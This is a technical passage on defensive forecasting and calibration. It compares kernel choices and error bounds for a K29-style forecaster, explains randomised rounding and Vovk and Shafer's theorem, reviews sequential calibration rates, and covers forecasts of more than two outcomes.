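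The bias is this total divided by the total weight of the rounds. If the tent's weights add up to 2,000, the bias near 0.3 is at most 0.13. After a million rounds with the same share of weight, it is at most 0.013. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the bound for the earlier strategy with 42 accounts never fell below $\epsilon$.

Vovk applies the bound to a softened interval, which has weight 1 inside and slopes down to 0 at each end. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the bound after 10,000 rounds is again about 258 if each slope is 0.1 wide, but rises to 577 if each is 0.02 wide. As the slopes narrow toward a sharp edge, the norm grows without limit and the guarantee disappears, as it must, given Dawid's sequence.

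The kernel's values all lie between 5/6 and 4/3, an even narrower range than that of $1+pp'$, which was too coarse to tell one part of the interval from another. What matters is which functions the space contains, not how far the kernel's values range. The space of $1+pp'$ contains only straight lines, while the Fermi–Sobolev space contains tents of every width. The difference is visible in the stake. As $p$ increases past $p'$, the slope of the Fermi–Sobolev kernel drops abruptly by 1. The slope of $S_n$ at $p$ is therefore

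$$p\sum_{i<n}e_i-\sum_{i<n,\;p_i<p}e_i ,$$

provided $p$ is not itself a past forecast. This compares the errors made at forecasts below $p$ with the share they would have if the errors were spread evenly over the interval.

The gentle slope also makes the root easier to find. Each past round contributes a slope of at most 1, compared with up to 43 for the Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=0.01$, so on round 1,000 Forecaster needs 19 bisection steps instead of 25 to guarantee $|S_n(p_n)|\le1/n$.

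### Narrow and broad kernels

The Fermi–Sobolev kernel has no width to tune, but it gives rather weak guarantees for narrow tests. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, use a related space with the kernel $\tfrac12\exp(-|z-z'|)$. If we drop the factor of one half and introduce a width $\ell$, the kernel becomes

$$K(p,p')=\exp(-|p-p'|/\ell).$$

In this kernel's space, a tent function of half-width $h$ inside the interval has squared norm $h/(3\ell)+\ell/h$, and the constant function 1 has squared norm $1+1/(2\ell)$. The table gives the resulting K29* bounds on the sum of weighted errors after 10,000 rounds.

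| Kernel | Constant 1 | Tent, half-width 0.1 | Tent, half-width 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi–Sobolev | 58 | 258 | 816 |
| Exponential, $\ell=1$ | 61 | 158 | 500 |
| Exponential, $\ell=0.1$ | 122 | 58 | 158 |
| Exponential, $\ell=0.01$ | 357 | 93 | 58 |

Each width gives its best guarantee for tests of a similar width. A narrow kernel can detect bias in a small range of forecasts, but it treats distant forecasts as unrelated, so small errors of the same sign can accumulate across the interval. This raises the bound for the overall average error to 357 when $\ell=0.01$. These figures are worst-case guarantees. On real weather, the errors may be much smaller and the ranking of the kernels may be different.

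A narrow test also draws on fewer rounds. If 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly, a tent of half-width 0.1 has a total weight of about 1,000, so a bound of 58 limits the bias to 0.058. A tent of half-width 0.01 has a weight of only 100, so the same bound limits the bias to 0.58, which is a very weak guarantee. Even with a matching kernel, a test that is ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With the Fermi–Sobolev kernel, it needs about a thousand times as many.

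Forecaster can combine several widths by averaging their kernels. The average of the three exponential kernels in the table is also a kernel, and its largest value is still 1. In its space, every function's norm is at most $\sqrt3$ times the smallest of its norms in the three original spaces. One run of K29* with the averaged kernel therefore guarantees bounds of about 106 for the constant and 100 for each tent. Forecaster should choose the kernel before the first round, because the proof adds up vectors in a single space. If he changes it later, the guarantee starts over from that round.

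If Forecaster knows exactly which tests an inspector will use, he can build the kernel from them. Take eleven tents of half-width 0.1, centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and let

$$K(p,p')=\sum_jI_j(p)I_j(p').$$

At most two tents overlap at any forecast, and their weights add up to 1, so $K(p,p)$ is at most 1. Each tent has norm at most 1. K29* then keeps the sum of weighted errors at or below 50 for each of the eleven tents, about a fifth of the bound for the Fermi–Sobolev kernel. A tent centred at 0.45 isn't in the kernel's function space, so it has no such guarantee.

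The number of tests matters more when they overlap heavily. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* uses the same construction for any finite set of $M$ continuous test functions with values between $-1$ and 1. All of them may be large in the same round, so $K$ can reach $M$ and the K29 bound becomes $\sqrt{MT}$ after $T$ rounds.

The Gaussian kernel is harder to judge by this method because its space contains only extremely smooth functions, which excludes every tent. But the space contains the kernel's own bell shape around any forecast $p^*$, with norm 1. With $\sigma=0.01$ in the convention of the first experiments, 10,000 evenly spread forecasts give a bell in the middle of the interval a total weight of about 354. K29* keeps the weighted errors at or below 50, so the bias is at most about 0.14.

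Vovk also proves a limit theorem for the Gaussian kernel. If the objects lie in a bounded box, the average weighted error tends to zero for every continuous test function, whatever the kernel's width. He calls this "somewhat counterintuitive". The proof relies on the fact that functions in the Gaussian space can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. A better approximation may have a much larger norm, though, so the theorem says nothing about how long the convergence takes. (Anyone copying the Gaussian formula from the paper should add the minus sign missing from its exponent.)

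### Adding the objects

Test functions of $p$ alone check calibration, and test functions of $x$ alone check resolution. Passing both kinds of test is not enough. Suppose four kinds of day are equally common and have the frequencies of rain shown in this table.

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.4 | 50% | 30% |
| Forecast 0.6 | 50% | 70% |

The forecasts are calibrated, since it rains on 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.6. They are also unbiased at each pressure, where the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50%. But they are wrong by ten percentage points on every kind of day.

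This difference determines how to combine a kernel for forecasts with a kernel for objects. Adding the kernels gives a space of functions of the form $g(p)+h(x)$, none of which can reveal the errors in the table. Multiplying them gives a space that includes the products $g(p)h(x)$, so Forecaster can also defend against a test restricted to low-pressure days with forecasts near 0.4.

Multiplying kernels weakens the bounds, because the norm of $g(p)h(x)$ is the product of the two norms, and the largest value of the kernel is the product of the two largest values. Suppose we rescale air pressure to run from 0 to 1 and use the Fermi–Sobolev kernel for both pressure and forecast. After 10,000 rounds, K29*'s bound is 298 for a tent in pressure alone, but 1,334 for the product of a tent in pressure and a tent in the forecast, each of half-width 0.1. If the product has a total weight of 2,000, its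 bias may still be as large as 0.67.

The Fermi–Sobolev kernel on $k$ numbers, including the forecast, can be as large as $(4/3)^k$. Each extra measurement raises this maximum and also multiplies the norm of the localised test by 4.47, which together multiply the bound by about 5.2. With five measurements, the bound is weaker than the trivial one until about 90 million rounds have passed, even if every round has full weight.

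A product of exponential kernels with matching widths avoids most of this growth. For the forecast and five measurements, its bound is only about $1.19\sqrt N$. But it doesn't solve the problem of many-dimensional objects, because the total weight in the test is too small. If a million rounds are spread evenly over the six dimensions, their total weight is about 1. Vovk and colleagues point out that the guarantee becomes useful only when the weight is much greater than $\sqrt N$, which is 1,000 in this case.

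Forecaster can get stronger guarantees by asking for less detail. He might divide pressure into low and high and use a kernel for objects that equals 1 for two days in the same category and 0 otherwise. Using the product of this kernel and the Fermi–Sobolev kernel is the same as running a separate forecaster for each category. If 5,000 days have low pressure, the bound for a tent of half-width 0.1 on those days is 183.

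With many yes-or-no measurements, he can restrict the tests to combinations of a few. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives a bound of $10\sqrt{d^sT}$ for test functions with values between $-1$ and 1 that combine at most $s$ of $d$ measurements. With 20 measurements taken in pairs, this is $200\sqrt T$, which falls below the trivial bound after 40,000 rounds. With triples, that takes 800,000 rounds. These tests check for bias on different kinds of object, but not at particular levels of the forecast.

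Adding kernels is the better choice when Forecaster has several separate aims. Perdomo and Recht propose

$$K=1+K_{\mathrm{FS}}(p,p')+pp'+x\cdot x' ,$$

where $K_{\mathrm{FS}}$ is the Fermi–Sobolev kernel. It makes the forecasts calibrated and also lets their Brier score compete with that of linear predictors. Each added kernel brings in new test functions without increasing the norm of any existing one, but it raises $\kappa_n$ and so weakens the bound for all of them. Forecaster can multiply a part of the kernel by a number greater than 1 to strengthen the guarantees that depend on it, at some cost to the others.

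### Smooth calibration

The smooth calibration error is a single number, which is often more convenient than a separate bound for each test function. It is the largest absolute value of the weighted sum of errors over all test functions of $p$ whose values and slopes stay between $-1$ and 1. Kakade and Foster introduced this kind of test in their work on deterministic calibration.

The Fermi–Sobolev kernel handles all these functions at once. Neither the square of the average nor the integral of the squared slope can exceed 1, so the norm is at most $\sqrt2$. With K29, the smooth calibration error after $T$ rounds is therefore at most

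$$\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac43}\cdot\sqrt T=\sqrt{8T/3},$$

and with K29* it is at most half of this, $\sqrt{2T/3}$. After 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 163 and 82, or 0.016 and 0.008 per round.

Perdomo and Recht give a bound of $\sqrt{2T}$ for K29, which leaves out the kernel's largest value of 4/3. Their bound of $2\sqrt T$ for the combined kernel doesn't follow from their figures either. If the objects have length at most 1, that kernel can reach 13/3, and the same calculation gives about $2.9\sqrt T$. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the bound of $\sqrt{2T}$ for linear test functions should be $2\sqrt T$. These corrections don't change the rate, but they matter to anyone who uses the constants to decide how long a record must be.

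Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain why a smooth measure is useful. Suppose half of all days are wet and Forecaster says 0.5 every day. He is perfectly calibrated. If he instead says 0.49 on dry days and 0.51 on wet ones, his forecasts are closer to the outcomes, but the usual calibration error, which compares forecast and frequency at each exact level, jumps from 0 to 0.49 per round. The smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.005. In general, moving the forecasts by an average of $d$ changes the smooth calibration error by at most $2d$ per round.

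Sorting the forecasts into bins doesn't remove the problem. In the same example, the measured error is almost zero with an odd number of bins and almost one half with an even number, because an even number puts a boundary at 0.5.

The smooth error is a weak test of narrow ranges, however. A tent of half-width 0.1 has a slope of 10, so we must divide it by 10 to make it a permitted function. The K29* bound of 82 then implies a bound of about 816 on the original tent's weighted errors, while calculating that bound directly gives 258. Someone who cares about forecasts near 0.3 is better off computing the bound for that test directly than inferring it from the smooth calibration error.

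Distance to calibration measures how far Forecaster would have to move his forecasts, in total, to make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, moving every forecast back to 0.5 makes them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01 per round. Perdomo and Recht cite a 2024 result of Mingda Qiao and Letian Zheng that the smooth calibration error differs from several versions of this distance by at most a constant times $\sqrt T$. K29 and K29* with the Fermi–Sobolev kernel therefore also keep those distances to at most the order of $\sqrt T$.

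Vovk's lower bound does not establish that $\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate, because his worst function need not satisfy the limit on slopes, and a forecaster can make the bound small by staying close to 0 or 1. In their September 2025 survey, Gopalan and Hu list an upper bound of order $T^{1/2}$ and a lower bound of order $T^{1/3}$ for both smooth calibration and distance to calibration. Ignoring constants, these bounds give total errors of 1,000 and 100 over a million rounds. The title of the 2026 paper *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* indicates that the gap has closed for smooth calibration. If the two rates meet at $\sqrt T$, only the constant in the K29* guarantee can be improved.

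## Randomising when the test has sharp cut-offs

K29's guarantee for a test function weakens as the function gets steeper, and there is no guarantee for an interval with sharp edges. But many inspectors use such intervals. If a weather service publishes whole percentages, people will check whether it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and count the 31% days separately.

Without rounding, K29 does badly on such a comparison. Its forecasts are decimals that rarely repeat, so nearly every day forms its own bin, and a single outcome of 0 or 1 is never close to a forecast like 0.5. Rounding groups days into shared bins, but rounding to the nearest value lets Reality play Dawid's sequence against the published forecasts. Forecaster can prevent this by rounding at random, as long as Reality chooses the outcome before the draw.

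### A stake that jumps

Suppose Skeptic stakes $+1$ if the forecast is below 0.5 and $-1$ otherwise. For any single forecast, one of the two outcomes gives Skeptic a gain of at least 0.5. If Forecaster instead tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, Skeptic's gains are as follows:

| Forecast | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.49 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
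| Average of the two | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If Forecaster randomises between 0.499 and 0.500, Skeptic's average gain falls to 0.0005. Forecaster can make this gain as small as he likes, but he cannot make it zero for both outcomes. For any forecast $p$, Skeptic's gains on a wet day and a dry day add up to $|1-2p|$. This sum is positive unless $p$ is exactly 0.5, and at 0.5 Skeptic gains 0.5 on a dry day. Any theorem about such strategies must therefore allow Skeptic a small profit.

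### Vovk and Shafer's theorem

Vovk and Shafer prove that randomising works against every bounded betting strategy, however irregular. They add a random number generator to the game and let Forecaster bet against its draws. Forecaster's capital for these bets, $F_n$, and Skeptic's capital, $K_n$, both start at 1 and may not fall below zero. Round $n$ runs as follows.

1. Skeptic announces a bounded function $S_n$, which gives his stake for every possible forecast.
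2. Forecaster announces a probability distribution $P_n$ over forecasts.
3. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$.
4. Forecaster announces a bet $f_n$ on the coming draw. Its average under $P_n$ must be zero or negative, so the odds are fair or worse.
5. The random number generator produces the forecast $p_n$.
6. Skeptic's capital changes by $S_n(p_n)(y_n-p_n)$, and Forecaster's side fund changes by $f_n(p_n)$.

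The theorem is that for any $\epsilon>0$, Forecaster has a strategy that ensures

$$K_n\le(1+\epsilon)F_n\qquad\text{for every } n.$$

So Skeptic can get rich only if Forecaster gets almost as rich by betting against the draws. A large side fund is evidence that the draws did not come from the announced distributions, just as a large $K_n$ is evidence against the forecasts.

In the first of the proof's two parts, Forecaster finds a distribution over forecasts that limits Skeptic's average gain. If he knew that Reality would send rain with probability $q$, he could announce $q$, and Skeptic's expected gain would be zero. If he had to choose from a fine enough grid of forecasts, announcing the value nearest $q$ would keep the expected gain below $\epsilon 2^{-n}$. By the minimax theorem, some distribution $P_n$ on the grid keeps the expected gain below this bound whether or not it rains, so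 Forecaster doesn't need to know $q$.

In the second part, Forecaster copies Skeptic's gain into his own bet, less the allowance:

$$f_n(p)=\frac{S_n(p)(y_n-p)-\epsilon2^{-n}}{1+\epsilon}.$$

This bet is legal because its average under $P_n$ is at most zero. Adding up the rounds gives

$$(1+\epsilon)F_n=K_n+\epsilon2^{-n},$$

which proves the inequality and also shows that the side fund never goes negative.

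When $\epsilon=0.01$, the allowance for the first day is $0.01/2=0.005$, and the coin toss between 0.49 and 0.50 meets it. If it rains, a draw of 0.49 raises Skeptic's capital to 1.51 and the side fund to 1.5, while a draw of 0.50 lowers both to 0.5.

The allowance $\epsilon2^{-n}$ suits a proof better than a program because it requires the grid spacing to halve every day, and after about fifty days the spacing is finer than double-precision arithmetic can represent. Any allowances that add up to at most $\epsilon$ will work. Over 10,000 days with $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, Forecaster can allow one millionth per day, and a spacing of two millionths is enough if the stakes never exceed 1.

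### What the theorem means for a finite record

If the random number generator is honest, the side fund is the money of a gambler who bets at fair or unfavourable odds. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches a given level, and therefore

$$\Pr(K_n \text{ ever reaches } C)\le\frac{1+\epsilon}{C}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, Skeptic has at most a 1.01% chance of ever multiplying his money by 100. If he were betting against the true probabilities, the bound would be 1%. As in Foster and Vohra's theorem, the probability in the 1.01% bound comes only from Forecaster's own draws.

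This guarantee is weaker than the theorem for continuous stakes, under which Skeptic's capital can never rise. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes the same contrast between protection that is certain when the forecaster is deterministic and protection that holds only in expectation when he randomises.

The result also covers tests that are not written as bets. Suppose a test of a fixed number of forecasts rejects true probabilities at most 5% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a randomising forecaster can pass such a test with probability at least 95% on every sequence. Vovk and Shafer derive a simplified version, in which all probabilities lie on a fixed finite grid, by turning the test into a betting strategy. They give each complete record the value 1 if the test rejects it and 0 if not, then work backwards one day at a time.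 The value before each day is the highest expected value under any forecast on the grid. The starting value is at most 0.05 because the test rejects true probabilities at most 5% of the time. Dividing every value by the starting value gives the strategy's capital, which begins at 1 and reaches at least 20 if the test rejects. If the random number generator works properly, the test rejects the randomising forecaster with probability at most 1/20.

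### Blurring the stakes

The minimax theorem shows that a suitable distribution exists but not how to find it. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk obtains the distribution from the deterministic theorem. He makes Skeptic's strategy continuous by averaging it over nearby forecasts, finds a safe forecast for the averaged strategy, and then draws the actual forecast at random from the points used in the average there.

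With two outcomes, this takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Forecaster evaluates Skeptic's stake on a grid and joins the values with straight lines. He first checks the ends of the interval and announces 0 or 1 if either is safe. Otherwise the joined-up stake crosses zero between two neighbouring grid points $a<b$, with $S(a)>0$ and $S(b)\le0$. Writing $p^*$ for the crossing point, he announces

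$$b\ \text{ with probability }\ \frac{p^*-a}{b-a},\qquad a\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

These probabilities make Skeptic's average stake zero. The outcome then drops out of his average gain, which is

$$(b-a)\,\frac{|S(a)|\,|S(b)|}{|S(a)|+|S(b)|}$$

whether it rains or not. If the stakes never exceed $B$ in size, this is at most $B(b-a)/2$.

Suppose the stake is $+3$ at 0.49 and $-1$ at 0.50. The straight line joining these two points crosses zero at 0.4975, so Forecaster announces 0.50 with probability 3/4 and 0.49 with probability 1/4. Skeptic's average gain is then 0.0075, whichever outcome occurs. A program can find the two neighbouring forecasts by bisection, which takes about twenty evaluations of the stake on a grid of half a million steps.

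Vovk's general proof handles more than two outcomes by blurring Skeptic's gain for each outcome instead of his stake. The inequality $K_n\le(1+\epsilon)F_n$ still holds. The proof also shows that the forecasts Forecaster randomises between can be as close together as he likes, and that he never needs more of them than there are possible outcomes, which means at most two for rain.

### Rounding K29 forecasts at random

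In Kakade and Foster's 2004 scheme, the forecaster is deterministic and an observer rounds the forecasts at random. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* states that if the observer rounds to precision $\Delta$, the long-run calibration error is at most $\Delta$ on every subinterval, with probability one. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) calls this use the most surprising property of smooth calibration.

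Perdomo and Recht turn the idea into a recipe for K29. Choose a grid with spacing $1/N$. On each round, compute the K29 forecast $p$ as usual and split $Np$ into a whole number $k$ and a fractional part $u$. Then publish

$$\frac{k+1}{N}\ \text{ with probability } u,\qquad \frac kN\ \text{ with probability } 1-u .$$

For example, with $N=20$ and $p=0.89$, $Np$ is 17.8, so the program publishes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.89.

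Perdomo and Recht's tutorial mistakenly swaps these two probabilities in both the formula and this example. A program that follows the printed rule would publish 0.86 on average instead of 0.89, and would always turn a forecast of exactly 0.85 into 0.90. Their proof uses the correct probabilities.

The program must make a fresh draw each day and store the unrounded forecast and its error for K29 to use later. Rounding barely reduces accuracy. Because the published forecast equals the unrounded one on average, the draw adds only its own variance, at most $1/(4N^2)$, to the expected Brier score. With $N=20$, that is about 0.0006.

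The method works because the probability of publishing a given grid value is a tent function of $p$, equal to 1 at that value and falling to 0 at the neighbouring grid values. The expected error in each of the inspector's bins is therefore continuous in $p$, even though the bins have sharp edges, so K29 can control it.

With the Fermi–Sobolev kernel, Perdomo and Recht show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error at every grid value after $T$ rounds is at most

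$$\sqrt T\left(\sqrt{\frac{8N+2}{3}}+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2(N+1)}{\delta}}\right)+\frac{T}{2N}.$$

The first term is K29's bound for a tent, the second covers unlucky rounding, and the third covers the distance between the published and the unrounded forecast. The derivation of the third term assumes that rounding moves a forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, but it can move one by nearly $1/N$. The bound is still correct because large moves are unlikely. A forecast at distance $u/N$ from a grid value moves there with probability $1-u$, so it contributes at most $u(1-u)/N$ on average, which never exceeds $1/(4N)$. The third term could therefore be $T/(4N)$.

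### One bin or all of them

Perdomo and Recht suggest $N=T^{1/3}$, which makes the bound grow like $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. They compare this with the $T^{2/3}$ that most sequential calibration algorithms achieve. But their bound is for one bin, while the usual rate is for $E_T$, the sum of the absolute errors in all the bins. $E_T$ is $T$ times the average absolute error in Hart's proof.

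The difference is large. After a million rounds with $N=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for one bin is about 25,400. If the forecasts are spread evenly, each bin contains only about 10,000 rounds, so the bound is uninformative. The sum of 101 such bounds is even weaker.

A direct calculation for the sum gives a better result, but the Fermi–Sobolev kernel is not well suited to it. The relevant test function may have to alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ from each grid point to the next, which makes its norm about $2N$. Even with K29*, the best choice of $N$ gives a sum of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds, the best $N$ is near 21 and the sum is about 0.05 per round.

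Forecaster can do better with the earlier kernel built from eleven tents, extended to one tent for each of the $N+1$ grid values. Its largest value is still 1, so K29* keeps the vector of the $N+1$ tent-weighted errors to a length of at most $\tfrac12\sqrt T$. The sum of their absolute values is at most $\sqrt{N+1}$ times that length. The luck of the rounding adds at most $\sqrt{(N+1)T/2}$ to the expected sum, and the distance moved adds at most $T/(2N)$. Altogether,

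$$\mathbb E[E_T]\le1.21\sqrt{(N+1)T}+\frac{T}{2N}.$$

With a million rounds and $N=100$, this is about 17,100, or 0.017 per round for all the bins together, which is smaller than the earlier bound for a single bin. If we merge neighbouring grid values into wider bins and compare the average forecast in each with the frequency of rain, the total error cannot be larger, since merging only lets errors cancel.

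### How fast the summed error can fall

The tent kernel reproduces the classical rate. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains the same trade-off for Foster's 1999 algorithm. On a grid of $m$ points, the algorithm can keep the errors to about $\sqrt{mT}$, and the coarseness of the grid adds about $T/m$. The two terms balance when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$.

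For more than twenty years nobody improved on the exponent 2/3. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered it by an unspecified positive amount. The proof uses chances to cancel old errors. Suppose forecasts of 0.7 have been too low. On a day when the chance of rain is 0.5, Forecaster can say 0.7 again, and the new error will tend to cancel the old one.

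Dagan and colleagues study this through a game on a row of cells, one for each forecast level. A plus in a cell means forecasts at that level have been too low, and a minus means they have been too high. Each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other may erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, and must then write a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs to remain at the end, and the second wants few. If the second player can keep the number of remaining signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ after $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, some forecaster has a summed error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$. Dagan and colleagues find such a strategy by repeatedly splitting the row in half. When a move in the right half has erased many minuses in the left, the second player can write more minuses afterwards and still keep the number of remaining signs low.

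In October 2026, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288, using a simpler strategy for the same game. Over a million rounds, the new rate is about 5% lower than $T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants. But the constant in the proof's bound for the game exceeds $10^{20}$, so the new guarantee is better than the classical one only on extremely long records.

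Both proofs first assume that Forecaster sees each day's true chance of rain, then use the minimax theorem to remove that assumption, so they don't provide a usable algorithm. In July 2026, Zhang found an algorithm that also beats $T^{2/3}$, but its running time grows like $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is roughly $10^{22}$ steps for a million rounds. For now, the classical methods are the practical choice for building a forecaster.

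Independent tosses of a fair coin give a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ on the error. Qiao and Valiant raised this bound to $T^{0.528}$ in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). They also introduced an earlier form of the sign game there, in which the first player can use each cell only once. Dagan and colleagues then raised the bound to $T^{0.54389}$, using a strategy for Reality that ignores the forecasts.

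| Bound on the summed error | Order | After a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, classical | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Upper, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds* | $T^{0.66294}$ | 9,500 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | $T^{0.54389}$ | 1,830 |
| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | $T^{0.528}$ | 1,470 |
| Lower, coin tosses | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

The best exponent for sharp bins is still unknown, but it is known to be above one half. Sharp bins are therefore harder than smooth calibration, for which K29 achieves a rate of $\sqrt T$ without randomising. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* proves that no forecaster can improve on that rate.

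Some papers prove a faster rate because their goal is easier to meet. Gupta and Ramdas only require forecasters to reach a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$, so the grid never has to become finer. The error per round then approaches $\epsilon$ at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, which they prove is the best possible in general.

### If Reality sees the draw

The guarantees for sharp bins hold even if Reality knows the unrounded K29 forecast, the probabilities of rounding up or down, and everything else except the day's draw.

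Suppose Reality does see the draw in the game with 0.49 and 0.50, and sends rain after 0.49 and a dry day after 0.50. Skeptic now gains at least 0.50 every time. Vovk and Shafer show that the inequality $K_n\le(1+\epsilon)F_n$ still holds, by having Forecaster announce in advance how his side bet will depend on the outcome. But the inequality now means something different, because the side fund grows along with Skeptic's capital even though the random number generator is fair. It grows because Reality chooses the outcome that makes each draw look suspicious.

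This matters when people act on the published number. Random rounding doesn't help with the council that salts the road at a published 50%, for example, because the council acts after seeing the result of the draw. The same problem arises if someone who influences the outcome can predict the random number generator's next draw.

Even then, the unrounded forecasts keep all of K29's guarantees for continuous tests, because these don't depend on secrecy. The published forecasts are within $1/N$ of the unrounded ones, so their smooth calibration error is larger by at most $2/N$ per round. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* likewise concludes that smooth calibration, unlike ordinary calibration, can be maintained despite a leak.

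Gupta and Ramdas remove the need for secrecy by changing how the inspector scores the forecasts. Foster's 1999 forecaster picks one of two neighbouring values at random, while theirs announces both and the inspector scores it on the better one. Their forecaster is deterministic, so there is no random draw for Reality to see. Its users have to accept a forecast such as "49% or 50%" instead of a single number.

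## Forecasting outcomes with more than two values

With two outcomes, a forecast is a single number, and Forecaster can find it by bisection. If a day may be dry, rainy or snowy, he needs three probabilities that add up to 1. Such a forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of dry, rainy or snowy weather. With more outcomes, it is a point in a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

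Forecaster can't run K29 separately for each kind of weather, because the three probabilities might not add up to 1. Suppose they add up to 1.2. Skeptic sells one ticket on each kind of weather for a total of 1.20 and pays out 1 on whichever comes true, so he is certain to gain 0.20. By selling more tickets, he can gain as much as he likes.

### Why bisection fails

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of dry, rainy and snowy weather. Skeptic can now buy any combination of tickets on the three outcomes. Suppose he chooses them so that, after paying for them, he gains

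$$p_3-p_2\ \text{ if dry},\qquad p_1-p_3\ \text{ if rainy},\qquad p_2-p_1\ \text{ if snowy}.$$

The forecast-weighted average of these gains is zero, so the bet is fair at Forecaster's prices. A forecast is safe if none of the three gains is positive. This requires $p_3\le p_2\le p_1\le p_3$, so the only safe forecast gives each kind of weather probability 1/3.

Bisection narrows in on a point where a gain changes sign. But Skeptic's gain on a dry day is zero along a whole line across the triangle, and most forecasts on that line are unsafe. At $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, for example, Skeptic gains nothing if it stays dry but 0.4 if it rains. This is possible because a gain on rainy days can balance a loss on snowy ones, whereas with only two outcomes of positive probability, a fair bet that gains nothing on one must also gain nothing on the other.

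### The general theorem and Levin's proof

A safe forecast still exists for any number of outcomes. In Vovk's statement of the theorem, Skeptic announces a function $S(\omega,p)$, which gives his gain for each outcome $\omega$ and forecast $p$. The function must satisfy two conditions.

- Its average over the outcomes, weighted by $p$, is zero or negative for every $p$.
- It is lower semicontinuous in $p$, which means that the gain at a forecast never exceeds the limit of the gains at forecasts approaching it.

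Forecaster can then ensure that Skeptic's capital never rises. The second condition is weaker than continuity, since it lets a gain drop suddenly at a single forecast. It rules out the bettor who stakes 1 on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and 1 against rain when it is 0.5 or above, because his gain on a dry day jumps from about $-0.5$ to $0.5$ when the forecast reaches 0.5. To meet the condition, he would have to lose at least 0.5 at a forecast of exactly 0.5, whether or not it rains, so Forecaster could safely announce 0.5.

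For each outcome $\omega$, the proof, which Vovk takes from Levin, uses the set $F_\omega$ of forecasts at which Skeptic doesn't gain if $\omega$ happens. Lower semicontinuity makes each set closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its points. Forecaster needs a point that belongs to all the sets. A 1929 theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz guarantees one if the sets for the corners of each face (a corner, an edge or something larger) together cover that face. This condition can be checked as follows for three kinds of weather.

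1. At the corner where Forecaster is certain of rain, Skeptic's average gain is his gain on rain. It is zero or negative, so the corner lies in $F_{\text{rain}}$.
2. On the edge between rain and snow, the average involves only those two gains. They can't both be positive, so every point of the edge lies in $F_{\text{rain}}$ or $F_{\text{snow}}$. The other corners and edges work in the same way.
3. Inside the triangle, the three gains can't all be positive, so the three sets cover it.

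In the example above, each set is half of the triangle, cut along the line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side. Any two halves overlap in a region, but all three meet only at the centre.

We can use Sperner's lemma to show that the three sets must meet. We divide the triangle into many small ones and label each vertex with an outcome whose set contains it. A vertex on an edge of the original triangle gets one of the labels at that edge's two corners. By the lemma, at least one small triangle then has all three labels. As the division becomes finer, a sequence of such triangles shrinks to a point, which belongs to all three sets because they are closed. With two outcomes, the lemma reduces to the fact that a row of points with different labels at its ends must have two neighbours with different labels.

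Vovk extends the proof to any compact set of outcomes, such as all temperatures within fixed limits. The forecast in that example is a probability distribution over temperatures. Any finite number of the sets have a forecast in common, so by compactness all of them do.

### Linear protocols

Vovk and colleagues give a more geometrical version that also covers forecasts of averages. Forecaster announces a vector $f$, Skeptic announces a vector $s$, and Reality chooses a vector $y$ from a bounded set. Skeptic gains the inner product $\langle s,\,y-f\rangle$.

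| Quantity to forecast | Reality's $y$ | Forecaster's $f$ | What Skeptic may buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $m$ kinds of weather | A 1 for the kind that occurs, 0 for the rest | $m$ probabilities | Tickets on each kind |
| A bounded number $t$ | $t$ | Expected value of $t$ | Tickets paying $t$ |
| A bounded number and its spread | $(t, t^2)$ | Expected values of $t$ and $t^2$ | Tickets paying $t$ and tickets paying $t^2$ |

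Forecaster must choose $f$ from the smallest closed convex set that contains all possible outcomes. Otherwise, Skeptic can guarantee a win of any size. In the last row, suppose $t$ lies between 0 and 1 and Forecaster forecasts a mean of 0.3 for it. His forecast of $t^2$ must then lie between 0.09 and 0.3, so the implied variance is at most 0.21.

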